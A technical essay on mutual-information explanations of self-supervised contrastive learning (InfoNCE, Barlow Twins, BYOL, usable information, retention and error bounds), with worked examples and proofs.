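SimCLR's projection head complicates the information-theoretic account because the loss acts on the head's output, z, but engineers discard the head after training and keep the layer before it, h. Chen and colleagues found that a linear readout of h was more than 10% better than one of z. In one test, they rotated each view at random by one of four angles. A classifier could identify the angle 67.6% of the time from h and 25.6% of the time from z, where guessing gives 25%. Because the two views were rotated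 independently, the angle was not shared information, and z lost it almost completely, as a minimal sufficient representation would. Theorems about such representations therefore describe z better than they describe h, the layer people use.

With more than two views, the simplest extension adds up the losses of several pairs. Tian, Krishnan and Isola either paired one core view with each of the others or used every possible pair. Four views form six pairs, so using every pair counts a factor shared by all four views six times and a factor shared by only two views once. The core version ignores anything that only the other views have in common. *Poly-View Contrastive Learning* (2024) develops objectives that treat many views together, because together they can hold more information about the thing they represent than a pair does. Sums over pairs also miss relationships that appear only when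 three or more views are considered together, such as XOR.

### Alignment and spread

The mutual information between two representations is a difference of two entropies:

I(z1;z2) = H(z1) − H(z1|z2)

The conditional entropy H(z1|z2) is low when the two views' representations are aligned, meaning that z2 nearly determines z1. The entropy H(z1) is high when representations are spread out, so that different inputs get different representations.

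An encoder that gives every input the same vector has perfect alignment and no spread. Both entropies and the mutual information are zero. This failure, called collapse, is the constant output that Becker and Hinton had to prevent. InfoNCE penalises it because all K candidates tie, which raises the loss to log K and lowers the bound to zero.

In the bit example, with z2 = v2, two sufficient representations each share 5 bits of mutual information with z2. (C,B) has a spread of 5 bits and H(z1|z2) = 0, while a full copy of v1 has a spread of 10 bits, of which 5 remain uncertain once v2 is known. An objective that weighted alignment more than spread would favour (C,B), and the encoder would discard the tag along with the noise.

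For continuous vectors, entropy also depends on scale. Doubling every coordinate of a d-dimensional vector adds d bits to both H(z1) and H(z1|z2), so the mutual information doesn't change. But if a method rewards spread separately, enlarging the outputs could improve the score, so such methods usually fix the scale, for example by giving every vector length one.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that InfoNCE itself splits in this way when vectors have length one. As the number of negatives grows, the loss minus log K approaches

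−(1/τ) E[z1·z2] + E log E′[exp(z·z′/τ)]

The first term averages over positive pairs and is smallest when paired vectors coincide. The second compares each vector z with a random vector z′ and is smallest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly, if any encoder can achieve that. On a finite set of images, the second term is a standard estimate of the entropy of z, up to a constant and a change of sign. A finite set can't have both perfect alignment and perfectly even coverage, because perfect alignment leaves only one point per image.

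Wang and Isola also trained encoders directly on a measure of alignment and a measure of spread, and matched or exceeded contrastive learning on later tasks. They measured spread by the average of exp(−t‖z−z′‖²) over random pairs of vectors, which only an even distribution on the sphere minimises. The average dot product would be a poor substitute because it is zero for an even distribution but also for an encoder that sends half the images to one point and half to the opposite point, and that encoder's output carries only one bit.

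*Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) derives a similar split for an input and its own representation. In *MVEB*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained with agreement plus entropy as the objective. They aimed for a minimal sufficient representation and assumed multi-view redundancy.

### Preventing collapse without negative pairs

Some Siamese methods use no negative pairs, so they need another way to keep their outputs spread out. Barlow Twins (2021) calculates, over a batch, the correlation between each output dimension for one view and each output dimension for the other. Its loss pushes the correlation between matching dimensions towards 1, which aligns the views, and all other correlations towards 0, which stops dimensions from duplicating one another. A constant output cannot reach the target of 1 because it does not correlate with anything.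 VICReg (2022), short for variance-invariance-covariance regularisation, minimises the distance between paired vectors and adds penalties when a dimension varies too little or when two dimensions vary together.

These losses control only variances and covariances, which determine the entropy if the outputs are Gaussian. A Gaussian vector with d dimensions and covariance matrix Σ has

H(z) = ½ log [ (2πe)^d |Σ| ]

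For given variances, the determinant |Σ|, which also appears in Zemel and Hinton's objective, is largest when all the covariances are zero. For non-Gaussian distributions, the formula gives only an upper limit on the entropy. Suppose A and B are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the encoder outputs A, B and their product AB. Every output has a variance of one and no two are correlated, so the variance and covariance penalties are zero. But A and B determine AB, so the vector carries two bits instead of three.

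BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent, 2020) has no penalty of this kind. Its online encoder, followed by a small predictor network, learns to match the output of a target encoder. The target's weights are a slowly moving average of the online encoder's weights, and a stop-gradient keeps the loss from adjusting them directly. The two encoders' weights therefore differ slightly, so BYOL is only approximately a Siamese network. The simpler SimSiam uses the same weights for both encoders and keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient.

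A constant output would give either method a perfect loss, so something about how training proceeds must explain why they usually avoid this collapse.

### Deriving these methods from mutual information

Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, trace both kinds of method to a single inequality, the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

I(z1;z2) ≥ E[f(z1,z2)] − log E′[exp f(z1,z2)]

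Here E averages over positive pairs and produces alignment, while E′ averages over randomly combined pairs and produces spread. Sabby and colleagues distinguish two ways to maximise the difference. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg update the processing of both views at once. The other way is to improve one encoder while the other stays fixed, then swap their roles. On this reading, the stop-gradient in BYOL and SimSiam keeps one side fixed.

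To arrive at Barlow Twins, they use a plain dot product as the critic and replace the spread term with the mean and variance of the scores for random pairs, a second-order Taylor approximation. Batch normalisation makes the mean roughly zero. With Cij for the correlation between dimension i of one view and dimension j of the other, what remains is close to the Barlow Twins loss:

−Σ Cii + Σ Cij² (the second sum over i ≠ j)

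The approximation is rough. It works when scores are small, but with d dimensions of unit variance, the scores of random pairs have a variance of at least d. For the 8,192 dimensions common in Barlow Twins, the standard deviation is at least about 90. The derivation explains the form of the loss but does not show that the loss bounds mutual information.

The argument for alternating updates also depends on two strong conditions: the alignment term must be concave in the encoder's weights, and the spread term must hardly change from step to step. Sabby and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks meet the concavity condition only near a local optimum, if at all. BYOL and SimSiam leave out the spread term, and the proposal is that the predictor takes its place.

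They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their own minimal method with alternating updates collapsed when they removed the spread term, and recovered when they added predictors without restoring the term. SimSiam collapsed without its predictor. When they replaced its loss with the full bound, SimSiam reached 88.4% accuracy without a predictor, against 89.7% for the original. These experiments are good evidence that the predictor and the spread term can each prevent collapse. It is less clear whether the predictor does so by approximating the spread term, since it could prevent collapse in another way.

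The minimal methods did less well on ImageNet100, which is larger and has 100 classes. The alternating version reached 70.7% against 81.1% for BYOL, perhaps partly because it used a smaller batch, and the joint version reached 73.4% against 79.0% for Barlow Twins. Estimated mutual information rose during training for every method. However, the bound that the minimal methods maximise uses a cosine without a temperature as its critic. Since the logarithm of an average exponential is at least the average of the exponents, the bound cannot exceed the mean cosine of positive pairs minus that of random pairs. For vectors of length one, this difference is at most 1, so the bound cannot exceed 1 nat (1.44 bits), even when the views share thousands of bits.

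*Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies a similar interpretation to DINO and related methods, in which a student network learns to reproduce the soft category assignments that a teacher network gives to another view. The cross-entropy between student and teacher provides alignment, but techniques that researchers introduced by experiment prevent collapse only implicitly. The paper's method, JEM, derives every term of its loss from a lower bound on mutual information. Invariant information clustering (2019) did not need such a bound, because it assigned each view to one of a limited number of clusters and maximised the mutual information between the assignments directly.

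Mishra, Ballester and Karatzas (2026), in *SMI*, start from the Gaussian formula instead. If two variables have correlation ρ and a Gaussian pattern of dependence, their mutual information is

I = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

SMI calculates ρ between the vectors of two views, treating their coordinates as repeated measurements of two variables, and applies this formula to every pair in the batch. After 300 epochs of training on ImageNet, it matched Barlow Twins at 71.4% and trailed BYOL's 72.5%. Its loss took about a tenth as many operations to calculate as that of Barlow Twins. With identical settings, it beat Barlow Twins on each of four smaller datasets, including by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on a set of dog breeds.

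SMI's loss is less closely connected to mutual information than its formula makes it appear. For positive pairs, the loss is lowest when the formula gives exactly 1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.93 or −0.93, so training does not maximize this quantity. The loss also lowers the quantity for negative pairs, which are views of different images. These pairs protect SMI against collapse, a protection Barlow Twins has to get by decorrelating dimensions.

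Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, fits a probability density to the two representations together. The loss is

−log p(z1,z2) = −log p(z2|z1) − log p(z1)

Huang interprets the conditional part as matching the views and the other part as regulating the volume the representations occupy. Contrastive learning appears as a limiting case in which the stored examples define the density.

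But the volume part has the opposite sign from its counterpart in mutual information. With a perfectly fitted density, the expected loss is H(z2|z1) + H(z1), so minimising it favours low values of both entropies, whereas maximising mutual information favours high entropy in the individual representations. Unless something else fixes the scale, an encoder can lower this loss by shrinking its outputs. Huang identifies a related failure, the "Mahalanobis Trace Trap", in which the term that should pull paired representations together becomes a constant because the covariance comes from the same batch that the loss evaluates. Huang's proposed remedies include learned prototypes and a weighted memory of past examples, with reported results that are competitive on image benchmarks.

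## Why more mutual information need not give a better representation, from 2019

An encoder is invertible if its output always determines its input. Such an encoder loses no information, so two invertible encoders give I(z1;z2) = I(v1;v2), the most that the data processing inequality allows. Invertible networks with random weights therefore maximise mutual information before any training. Exact mutual information would also be useless for training them, because every setting of the weights gives the same value and the gradient is zero everywhere.

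*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, by Michael Tschannen, Josip Djolonga and colleagues at Google, uses compressed files to illustrate the problem. Suppose each encoder saves its view in a lossless format such as PNG. The file determines the image exactly, so mutual information is at its maximum. Yet a linear classifier trained on the file's raw bits would probably do worse than one trained on the pixels.

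A much smaller change can have the same effect. In the photograph example, let C1 be one of the two class bits and B1 one of the three background bits. The encoder copies v1 but replaces C1 with D = C1 XOR B1. Since D XOR B1 gives back C1, the encoder is invertible and keeps all ten bits. But neither D nor B1 alone provides any information about C1. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, cannot get a lower cross-entropy loss on C1 than by always predicting 50%.

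### Training on halves of digits

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested what happens when a network trains on a lower bound instead of the exact quantity. They cut images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection into top and bottom halves and used the halves as views. A linear classifier then had to name the digit from the representation of the top half. Given raw pixels, it was right about 85% of the time, while small networks trained with labels reached about 94%. The batch size was 128, which caps InfoNCE at ln 128 = 4.85 nats, and the reported curves are averages over 20 runs. The team also used a second lower bound, NWJ, which has no such cap:

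I(v1;v2) ≥ E[f(v1,v2)] − (1/e) E′[exp f(v1,v2)]

As before, E averages over positive pairs and E′ over random ones.

Their first encoders were invertible by design. Each of the 30 layers left some numbers unchanged and used them to calculate a reversible change to the rest. The true mutual information therefore stayed constant throughout training, but the value of the bound and the accuracy of the linear classifier both rose.

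This is probably because the critic in these runs was bilinear. It multiplied each number in z1 by each number in z2 and took a weighted sum of the products, so it could use shared information only in a form that those products capture. Training can then raise the bound by changing the form of the information without changing its amount, and a form that suits a bilinear critic tends to suit a linear classifier too.

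The same architecture can also produce a worse representation. In another run, the team trained an invertible encoder against a linear classifier. The classifier learned to recognise digits, while the encoder learned to push the classifier's predicted probabilities for the ten digits as close to equal as possible. Accuracy fell below that of a linear classifier on raw pixels, although mutual information was still at its maximum. The paper shows only one such run, but that is enough to prove that such encoders exist.

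The next experiment used a network that could be invertible but did not have to be. At the start of training, its output was almost a copy of its input. The team added the same random noise to both halves, which made the noise shared information, so an encoder that discarded it would lower the true mutual information. During training, the bound and the accuracy rose, while the network became steadily harder to invert numerically, apparently because it suppressed much of the noise. Training on the bound had therefore moved the encoder away from a copy that was already optimal in true mutual information, the quantity the bound is supposed to approximate.

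If mutual information is what matters, a more flexible critic should help, because it can make the bound tighter. The team compared the bilinear critic with two neural critics of about 40,000 weights each, one that processed the two representations separately and took a dot product, and one that processed them together. The joint critic gave the highest NWJ value, but its encoders were barely more accurate than raw pixels. The bilinear critic gave the lowest value and the best accuracy. Perhaps a flexible critic can untangle the shared information itself, so the encoder has less need to.

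Finally, the team trained two kinds of encoder to the same bound on mutual information, either 2 or 4. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, clearly beat a fully connected network of similar size. When trained with labels, both architectures reached about 94% accuracy, so the fully connected network was capable of the task.

The results for invertible encoders are counterexamples and hold in general, but the comparisons of critics and architectures come from one small, easy dataset. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) provide broader evidence in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. On images and text, they found that different architectures and training algorithms gave very different results on later tasks, even with the same views and contrastive loss. They also proved that guarantees based only on the views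 and the loss can be vacuous.

### What a sample can certify

Measuring mutual information is a separate difficulty. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N sampled pairs and reports a lower bound that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the distribution of the data. They prove that, for N of at least 50, the reported value will be at most

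2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. The 300 million image-text pairs behind Intern-S1-Pro's vision encoder could certify about 44 nats, or 64 bits. Certifying 200 bits would take around 10²⁹ pairs.

A simpler version of their proof shows why. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution p of positive pairs and the distribution q of random pairs. Suppose we know p exactly but have only N samples from q. Replace q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. Every pair is at least 1/N times as likely under the mixture as under p, so the divergence is at most ln N. But with probability at least 1/4, none of the N samples comes from p, and the samples are then distributed exactly like samples from q. A method that is reliable for the mixture therefore cannot often give an estimate above ln N for q either, however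 large the true divergence is.

This limit applies to every distribution-free lower bound, whereas the log K cap from the previous section applies to InfoNCE. It contradicts a published theorem that a polynomial number of samples is enough for MINE, a neural estimator. McAllester and Stratos found the error in the theorem's proof. Assumptions about the distribution might allow larger guarantees. They propose giving up the guarantee instead and estimating two entropies separately, then subtracting them, which yields neither an upper nor a lower bound. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

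An encoder can still learn hundreds of shared bits, but nobody can use a certified value of the bound to confirm that it has.

### Distances between representations

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues proposed that metric learning explains the success of these methods better. Metric learning trains an encoder to place an example closer to a positive partner than to negative ones. Dividing the top and bottom of the InfoNCE fraction by the true partner's term turns the loss into the average of

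log [ 1 + Σ exp( f(v1,wj) − f(v1,wd) ) ]

where the sum runs over the negatives wj and wd is the true partner. With a shared encoder and a dot product as the critic, this is the multi-class K-pair loss that Kihyuk Sohn introduced for metric learning in 2016. On this account a simple critic is desirable, because it forces the encoder to arrange the representations so that a simple comparison works.

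Metric learning also treats the choice of negatives as part of the method. The proof that InfoNCE bounds mutual information requires independent negatives, but practitioners often choose negatives that are harder to tell apart from the positive. Van den Oord and colleagues found that speech from the same speaker made better negatives than speech from a mixture of speakers. The bound can fail when negatives are not independent. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* tests this with Gaussian data by adding a common random offset to all the pairs in a batch. The true mutual information is about 0.02 nats, but the parts that vary within a batch share 0.83 nats, and the InfoNCE estimate was higher than the true value.

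Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, defended the information-theoretic account by extending the bound to negatives drawn from a restricted set of difficult examples. Their objectives improved on earlier methods in classification and object detection. They found that the choice of views and negatives was critical, so they agree with the metric-learning account on what matters in practice.

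Wang and Isola split InfoNCE into alignment and uniformity, their name for even spread on the sphere. Alignment requires z1 and z2 to be close, whereas the conditional entropy H(z1|z2) is zero whenever z2 determines z1, even if the two vectors point in opposite directions. Closeness helps a linear classifier, because a class whose vectors cluster together on the sphere occupies a cap, which a plane can cut off.

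Wang and Isola measured both properties in 306 encoders trained on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and the best encoders did well on both. They then took a poorly trained encoder and continued training it. Optimising only one property lowered accuracy, and optimising both raised it. Direct training on the two measures gave mixed results against the ordinary contrastive loss:

| Data and task | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
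|---|---|---|
| STL-10, objects | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet-100, objects | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, objects | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Sentences, opinion of a film | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Sentences, opinion of a product | 83.86% | 80.95% |

Alignment and uniformity do not determine which images end up as neighbours. An encoder could give each training image its own point, use that point for all views of the image, and scatter the points evenly but at random. It would score as well as possible on both measures, but images of cats would lie beside images of lorries. *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) cites an earlier finding that perfect alignment and uniformity do not ensure good performance. *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (2023) adds that, if the hidden factors can be labelled in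 any way, there is always a labelling for which a linear predictor on an optimal representation does no better than chance.

*Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) suggests that overlap between views of different images keeps real encoders from spreading a class's representations apart. Strong cropping and distortion can make views of two cats look alike, so aligning each cat's views also pulls the two cats' representations together. Chains of such overlaps can bring a whole class together. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) develops this into guarantees that do not assume conditional independence. *Perfect Alignment May be Poisonous to Graph Contrastive Learning* objects that strong distortions also make alignment harder, so overlap may not be what makes the methods work.

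### Information that a limited predictor can use

Another response is to change the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an intercepted message in code. It carries high mutual information about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decipher it, but it is of no use to someone who can't. They therefore fix a class V of allowed predictors and define

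H_V(T|z) = lowest average of −log f[z](T) over all f in V

I_V(z→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|z)

Here f[z](T) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the correct target after seeing z, and H_V(T) is the lowest loss without seeing z. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, I_V is the variance that a linear regression explains, or R² before dividing by the total variance.

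In the XOR example, let V be the set of logistic regression models. For these models, D and B1 contain 0 bits of usable information about C1, although the mutual information between (D, B1) and C1 is 1 bit. An encoder that computes D XOR B1 raises the usable information to 1 bit, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), a feature creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

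Usable information is much easier to estimate than mutual information. For bounded linear predictors, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. But estimating usable information requires choosing V and having labels for T, so it can be used to evaluate an encoder for a known task but not, by itself, to guide training without labels.

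### Better estimates without better representations

If contrastive learning worked because it estimated mutual information accurately, a more accurate version of InfoNCE should train better encoders. Ryu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with InfoNCE-anchor, which adds the option that none of the candidates is the true partner. This removes the arbitrary function of v1 from the best critic, so the scores determine the density ratio p(v1,v2) / (p(v1) p(v2)) directly. The estimates are then much more accurate on benchmarks with 2 to 10 bits of mutual information.

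The anchor did not improve the encoders. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a linear readout classified 65.98% of images correctly with ordinary InfoNCE and 65.74% with the anchor. A loss based on yes-or-no judgements reached 61.69%. Another loss, which in theory has the same ideal critic as the anchored version, reached only 4.33%. The comparison covers one dataset and one architecture, but it isolates the effect of the estimate's accuracy better than the MNIST experiments did.

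Accuracy did help when the task used the estimate directly. In the same study, the team used the estimated density ratio for each pair of proteins to predict whether they interact. InfoNCE-anchor scored best on both groups of proteins. Ordinary InfoNCE could not do the task because its estimate of the ratio includes an arbitrary function.

Mutual information has remained useful for designing losses, as in Sabby and colleagues' 2025 derivation and in *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026). This does not conflict with Ryu and colleagues' result, since a bound can lead to a good loss even if its value is a poor measure of the encoder's quality.

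*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) provides a real counterpart to the PNG thought experiment. It trained linear classifiers on ImageNet using several frozen representations, including the compact code from which the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 reconstructs pictures. The classes were very hard to separate linearly in this code, while SigLIP 2 and other encoders gave high accuracy. Unlike PNG, the code is lossy, so lost detail could explain some of the gap.

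A poor linear readout therefore does not show that information is missing. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) notes that linear readouts suit joint-embedding networks but underrate networks trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, which spread their information over many patches. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) splits the error of a linear readout into four parts and estimates them for 169 vision models. One part measures how usable the representation is, and another measures how well the readout generalises from its training examples.

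Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, propose a measure for yes-or-no tasks. Let T be +1 or −1 equally often, and let the r components of z be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. Their measure is

B = ‖E[T z]‖²

which is the share of the variance in T that a linear regression on z explains. Invertible linear maps leave B unchanged if one restores the scaling afterwards, but other invertible maps can change it completely. With the bits of the XOR example coded as ±1, C1 is the product of D and B1 and is uncorrelated with both, so B is 0. If z contains C1 itself, B is 1.

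B also limits how many labels a simple classifier needs. Take a classifier that averages m labelled examples per class and assigns each new example to the nearer average. Its expected error is at most

1 − B + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB)

With 10 dimensions and 100 examples per class, the formula limits the error to at most 14% when B = 0.95, but gives 60% when B = 0.5, which is no guarantee.

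Luthra and colleagues measured B for 40 attributes of photographed faces, using encoders trained with VICReg, Barlow Twins and other methods. B came close to 1 for the most recoverable attributes with a moderate number of dimensions, but the average over all 40 was lower. Ease of readout therefore varies by task even within one representation, and a single value of I(z1;z2) cannot reflect that variation.

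The mutual information I(z1;T) between the representation z1 and the target T still limits how well any classifier can predict T from z1. If it is zero, no classifier can beat chance. A high value guarantees only that some function of z1 predicts T well, and that function may be as complicated as a PNG decoder followed by an image classifier.

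## Bounds on what the representation keeps of a target variable, from 2020

An encoder trained without labels can still come with a guarantee about I(z1;T), the information its output carries about a later target. The representation z1 has to be sufficient for the other view, and the unshared target information, ε = I(v1;T|v2), has to be small. Then z1 keeps almost everything that v1 reveals about the target:

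I(z1;T) ≥ I(v1;T) − ε

Federici and colleagues built their method on the case ε = 0, where ε is the tolerance that Sridharan and Kakade had used in 2008. Tsai, Wu and colleagues stated the bound for any ε in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective* (2020).

### Proof of the retention bound

Encoding v1 as z1 loses exactly I(v1;T|z1) of the information about T, as the derivation of the data processing inequality showed. The proof limits this loss to ε:

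| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| I(v1;T\|z1) ≤ I(v1;T,v2\|z1) | Adding v2 to the target cannot reduce what v1 reveals |
| = I(v1;v2\|z1) + I(v1;T\|z1,v2) | Chain rule |
| = I(v1;T\|z1,v2) | z1 is sufficient, so I(v1;v2\|z1) = 0 |
| ≤ I(v1;T\|v2) = ε | z1 comes from v1 alone |

The final inequality uses the chain rule again. Expanding I(v1,z1;T|v2) in both orders gives I(v1;T|v2) = I(z1;T|v2) + I(v1;T|z1,v2), because z1 adds no information about T once v1 is known. Dropping the nonnegative term I(z1;T|v2) gives the inequality.

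The proof discards two non-negative terms along the way. Restoring them gives the exact loss for a sufficient representation:

I(v1;T|z1) = ε − I(z1;T|v2) − I(v1;v2|z1,T)

In the photograph example, ε is the 1 bit carried by the tag. The minimal sufficient representation (C,B) makes both subtracted terms zero, so it loses the full bit and the bound is tight. The larger representation (C,B,U) has I(z1;T|v2) = 1 and loses nothing. The other subtracted term matters when the target depends on a combination of the views. In the earlier XOR example, ε is also 1 bit, but no information about T can be lost because v1 alone has none.

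For a real network, which is never exactly sufficient, I(v1;v2|z1) stays in the calculation, and the bound becomes

I(z1;T) ≥ I(v1;T) − ε − I(v1;v2|z1)

Federici and colleagues prove this version too. An encoder that misses 2 bits of the shared information could miss up to 2 bits about the target on top of ε.

The main corollary assumes redundancy in both directions, I(v1;T|v2) = I(v2;T|v1) = 0, and concludes that I(z1;T) = I(v1,v2;T), so a representation of one view is as informative about the target as both views together. If only v1 is redundant, z1 still keeps all the target information in v1, but v2 may contain target information that z1 lacks.

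For views made by distorting one original x, redundancy follows from a simpler condition. Federici and colleagues show that two independent distortions are redundant if neither removes any information about the target. The same argument works when they remove some:

ε ≤ I(x;T) − I(v2;T)

The right-hand side is the target information lost in making v2. Someone who knows the task can therefore limit ε by checking how well the distorted images still predict the target.

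### Shared information that has nothing to do with the task

The retention bound limits what an encoder loses. Tsai and colleagues also asked how much useless information it must keep. Their answer is that even the minimal sufficient representation retains all the shared irrelevant information:

I(z1;v1|T) = I(v1;v2|T)

In the photograph example, this is the three-bit background. An encoder trained with labels could drop it, but one trained on pairs cannot distinguish it from the class.

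The result needs conditions that the paper's proof does not secure. The proof relies on a chain v2 – T – v1 – z1, in which each variable depends on earlier ones only through its neighbour. Taken literally, the chain makes the views independent given the target, so I(v1;v2|T) would be zero and there would be nothing to retain. The chain rule gives a formula for any representation z1 of v1 without this assumption:

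I(z1;v1|T) = I(v1;v2|T) − I(v1;v2|z1,T) + I(z1;v1|v2,T)

The theorem holds when the last two terms vanish, or happen to cancel.

The subtracted term vanishes for a sufficient z1 if T does not depend on v2 once v1 is known. It also vanishes if ε is zero. It is at most the smaller of I(v1;T|v2) and I(v2;T|v1), so a sufficient encoder can discard shared irrelevant information only if each view adds information about the target once the other is known. In the extreme case, XOR, I(v1;v2|T) is 1 bit, but v1 carries no information about v2, so an encoder with a constant output is sufficient and keeps nothing. Milder cases are common. For example, if annotators label the whole photograph, and one crop shows the animal's head while the other shows its tail, each crop may add information about the label.

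The added term, I(z1;v1|v2,T), is information in z1 that neither the other view nor the target accounts for. Tsai and colleagues set it to zero because the minimal representation has the lowest possible H(z1|v2), but that minimum need not be zero.

### When no representation holds only what the views share

Let v1 be a fair bit, and let v2 be a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The views share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A sufficient representation z1 of v1 must predict v2 as well as v1 does. The probability that v2 is 0 is 90% when v1 is 0 and 10% when v1 is 1, so z1 must determine v1 exactly. The minimal sufficient representation is therefore the whole bit, including 0.47 bits that the views do not share. If the later task is unrelated to v1, the encoder keeps 1 bit of irrelevant information rather than the 0.53 bits the theorem gives.

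By the same reasoning, the minimal sufficient representation of v1 for any pair of views is the predicted distribution p(v2|v1). Two inputs can share a representation only if they lead to the same predictions about the other view.

Whether a representation can hold exactly the shared information depends on an older quantity. Péter Gács and János Körner defined common information as the entropy of the largest variable that someone could calculate from either view alone. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, write it as

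C(v1;v2) = max H(z), where z = f(v1) = g(v2)

Common information is often much smaller than mutual information and can never exceed it, because H(z) is the information that f(v1) and g(v2) share, and processing the views cannot increase what they share. In the noisy-bit example, every combination of v1 and v2 can occur, so f and g always agree only if both are constant, which makes H(z) zero. Kleinman and colleagues note that two variables generally cannot be split into private parts and a common part that holds exactly their mutual information.

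Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, turned the ideal case into a criterion called Minimum Necessary Information:

I(z1;v1) = I(z1;v2) = I(v1;v2)

Fischer observed that the condition may be impossible to meet, and held that meeting it requires v1 to determine v2, as it usually does when v2 is a class label. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data* that this requirement is too strict. The photograph example confirms this, since (C,B) carries exactly 5 bits about each view although neither crop determines the other.

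For discrete views, the criterion is attainable exactly when common information equals mutual information. This happens when the possible pairs fall into blocks, each view alone identifies the block, and the views are independent within each block. In the photograph example, the blocks are the 32 combinations of class and background. Wang and colleagues give a looser condition, requiring independence only within sets of values where every combination can occur. This condition is not sufficient. For example, if (v1,v2) is equally likely to be (1,1), (1,2) or (2,2), every such set has a single value for one of the views, so independence is trivial, but the criterion still cannot be met.

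| Views | Mutual information (bits) | Common information (bits) | Minimal sufficient representation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crops in the photograph example | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A fair bit and a copy with 10% errors | 0.53 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1), (1,2) or (2,2), equally likely | 0.25 | 0 | 0.92 |
| S OR A, and S OR D, with fair bits S, A and D | 0.07 | 0 | 0.81 |

The OR example comes from Wang and colleagues. When the first view is 1, nobody can tell whether S or A caused it, so no encoder can extract S alone. They describe a similar situation in drug screening, where a molecule's structure determines its full mechanism but images of treated cells reveal only the mechanisms that kill cells. Real views are noisy, so exact minimality is probably rare outside constructed examples.

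Their solution is to give up exact sufficiency and maximise

I(z1;v2) − β I(z1;v1|v2)

where β sets the price of information that the other view does not share. If Minimum Necessary Information is attainable, any positive β leads to it. Otherwise, β controls a trade-off. For the noisy bit with β = 1, the best encoder deliberately reports the wrong value about 5.5% of the time. It then carries 0.69 bits about v1 and 0.41 about v2, compared with 1 and 0.53 for an exact copy. Once β exceeds about 1.8, the best encoder outputs a constant.

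A penalty of this kind can also make an encoder favor some shared factors over others. In one synthetic test by Wang and colleagues, the views shared 50 dimensions, of which 15 appeared unchanged in both views and 35 were mixed with private factors and noise. As β rose to about 10, the ratio of the encoder's weights on unchanged inputs to those on mixed inputs rose from about 20 to nearly 80. It then fell to 1 when a very large β made the representations collapse. The encoder therefore gave up shared information that it could not extract without private details.

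### From bits to classification errors

A bound in bits does not directly tell a user how many mistakes to expect. The Bayes error rate, Pe, is the error of the best possible classifier that sees only z1. For a given value of z1, this classifier picks the most probable label. If that label has probability m, no label has a higher one, so the entropy of T is at least −log m. Averaging over z1 gives

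−log(1 − Pe) ≤ H(T|z1)

and, in bits, Pe ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(T|z1)). By the retention bound, H(T|z1) is at most H(T|v1) + ε, so

Pe ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(T|v1) − ε)

In the photograph example, the first crop determines the target, so H(T|v1) = 0 and ε = 1, which gives a bound of 0.5. The best classifier on (C,B) always gets the class right but has to guess the tag, so its true error is also 0.5.

Tsai and colleagues replaced H(T|v1) with an upper limit based on the supervised error rate so that they could compare z1 with a representation trained on labels. That limit adds one bit even if the supervised error is zero. Their bound for the photograph example is 0.75. With ε = 0 and a perfect supervised classifier, it would still be 0.5, which is no better than guessing for a yes-or-no label. They acknowledge that the bound is loose and give a tighter version in an appendix, which brings the photograph example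 back to 0.5.

Another of their bounds applies to any representation and does not mention ε. Apart from a term for estimation error, it replaces H(T|z1) with

H(T) + I(v1;v2|T) + I(z1;v1|v2,T) − I(z1;v2)

It appears to show that irrelevant information raises the error, but the photograph example suggests caution:

| Representation | Bound from H(T\|z1) | Bound from the longer expression | True error |
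|---|---|---|---|
| (C,B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (C,B,U) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| v1 itself | 0 | 0.875, the error of guessing | 0 |

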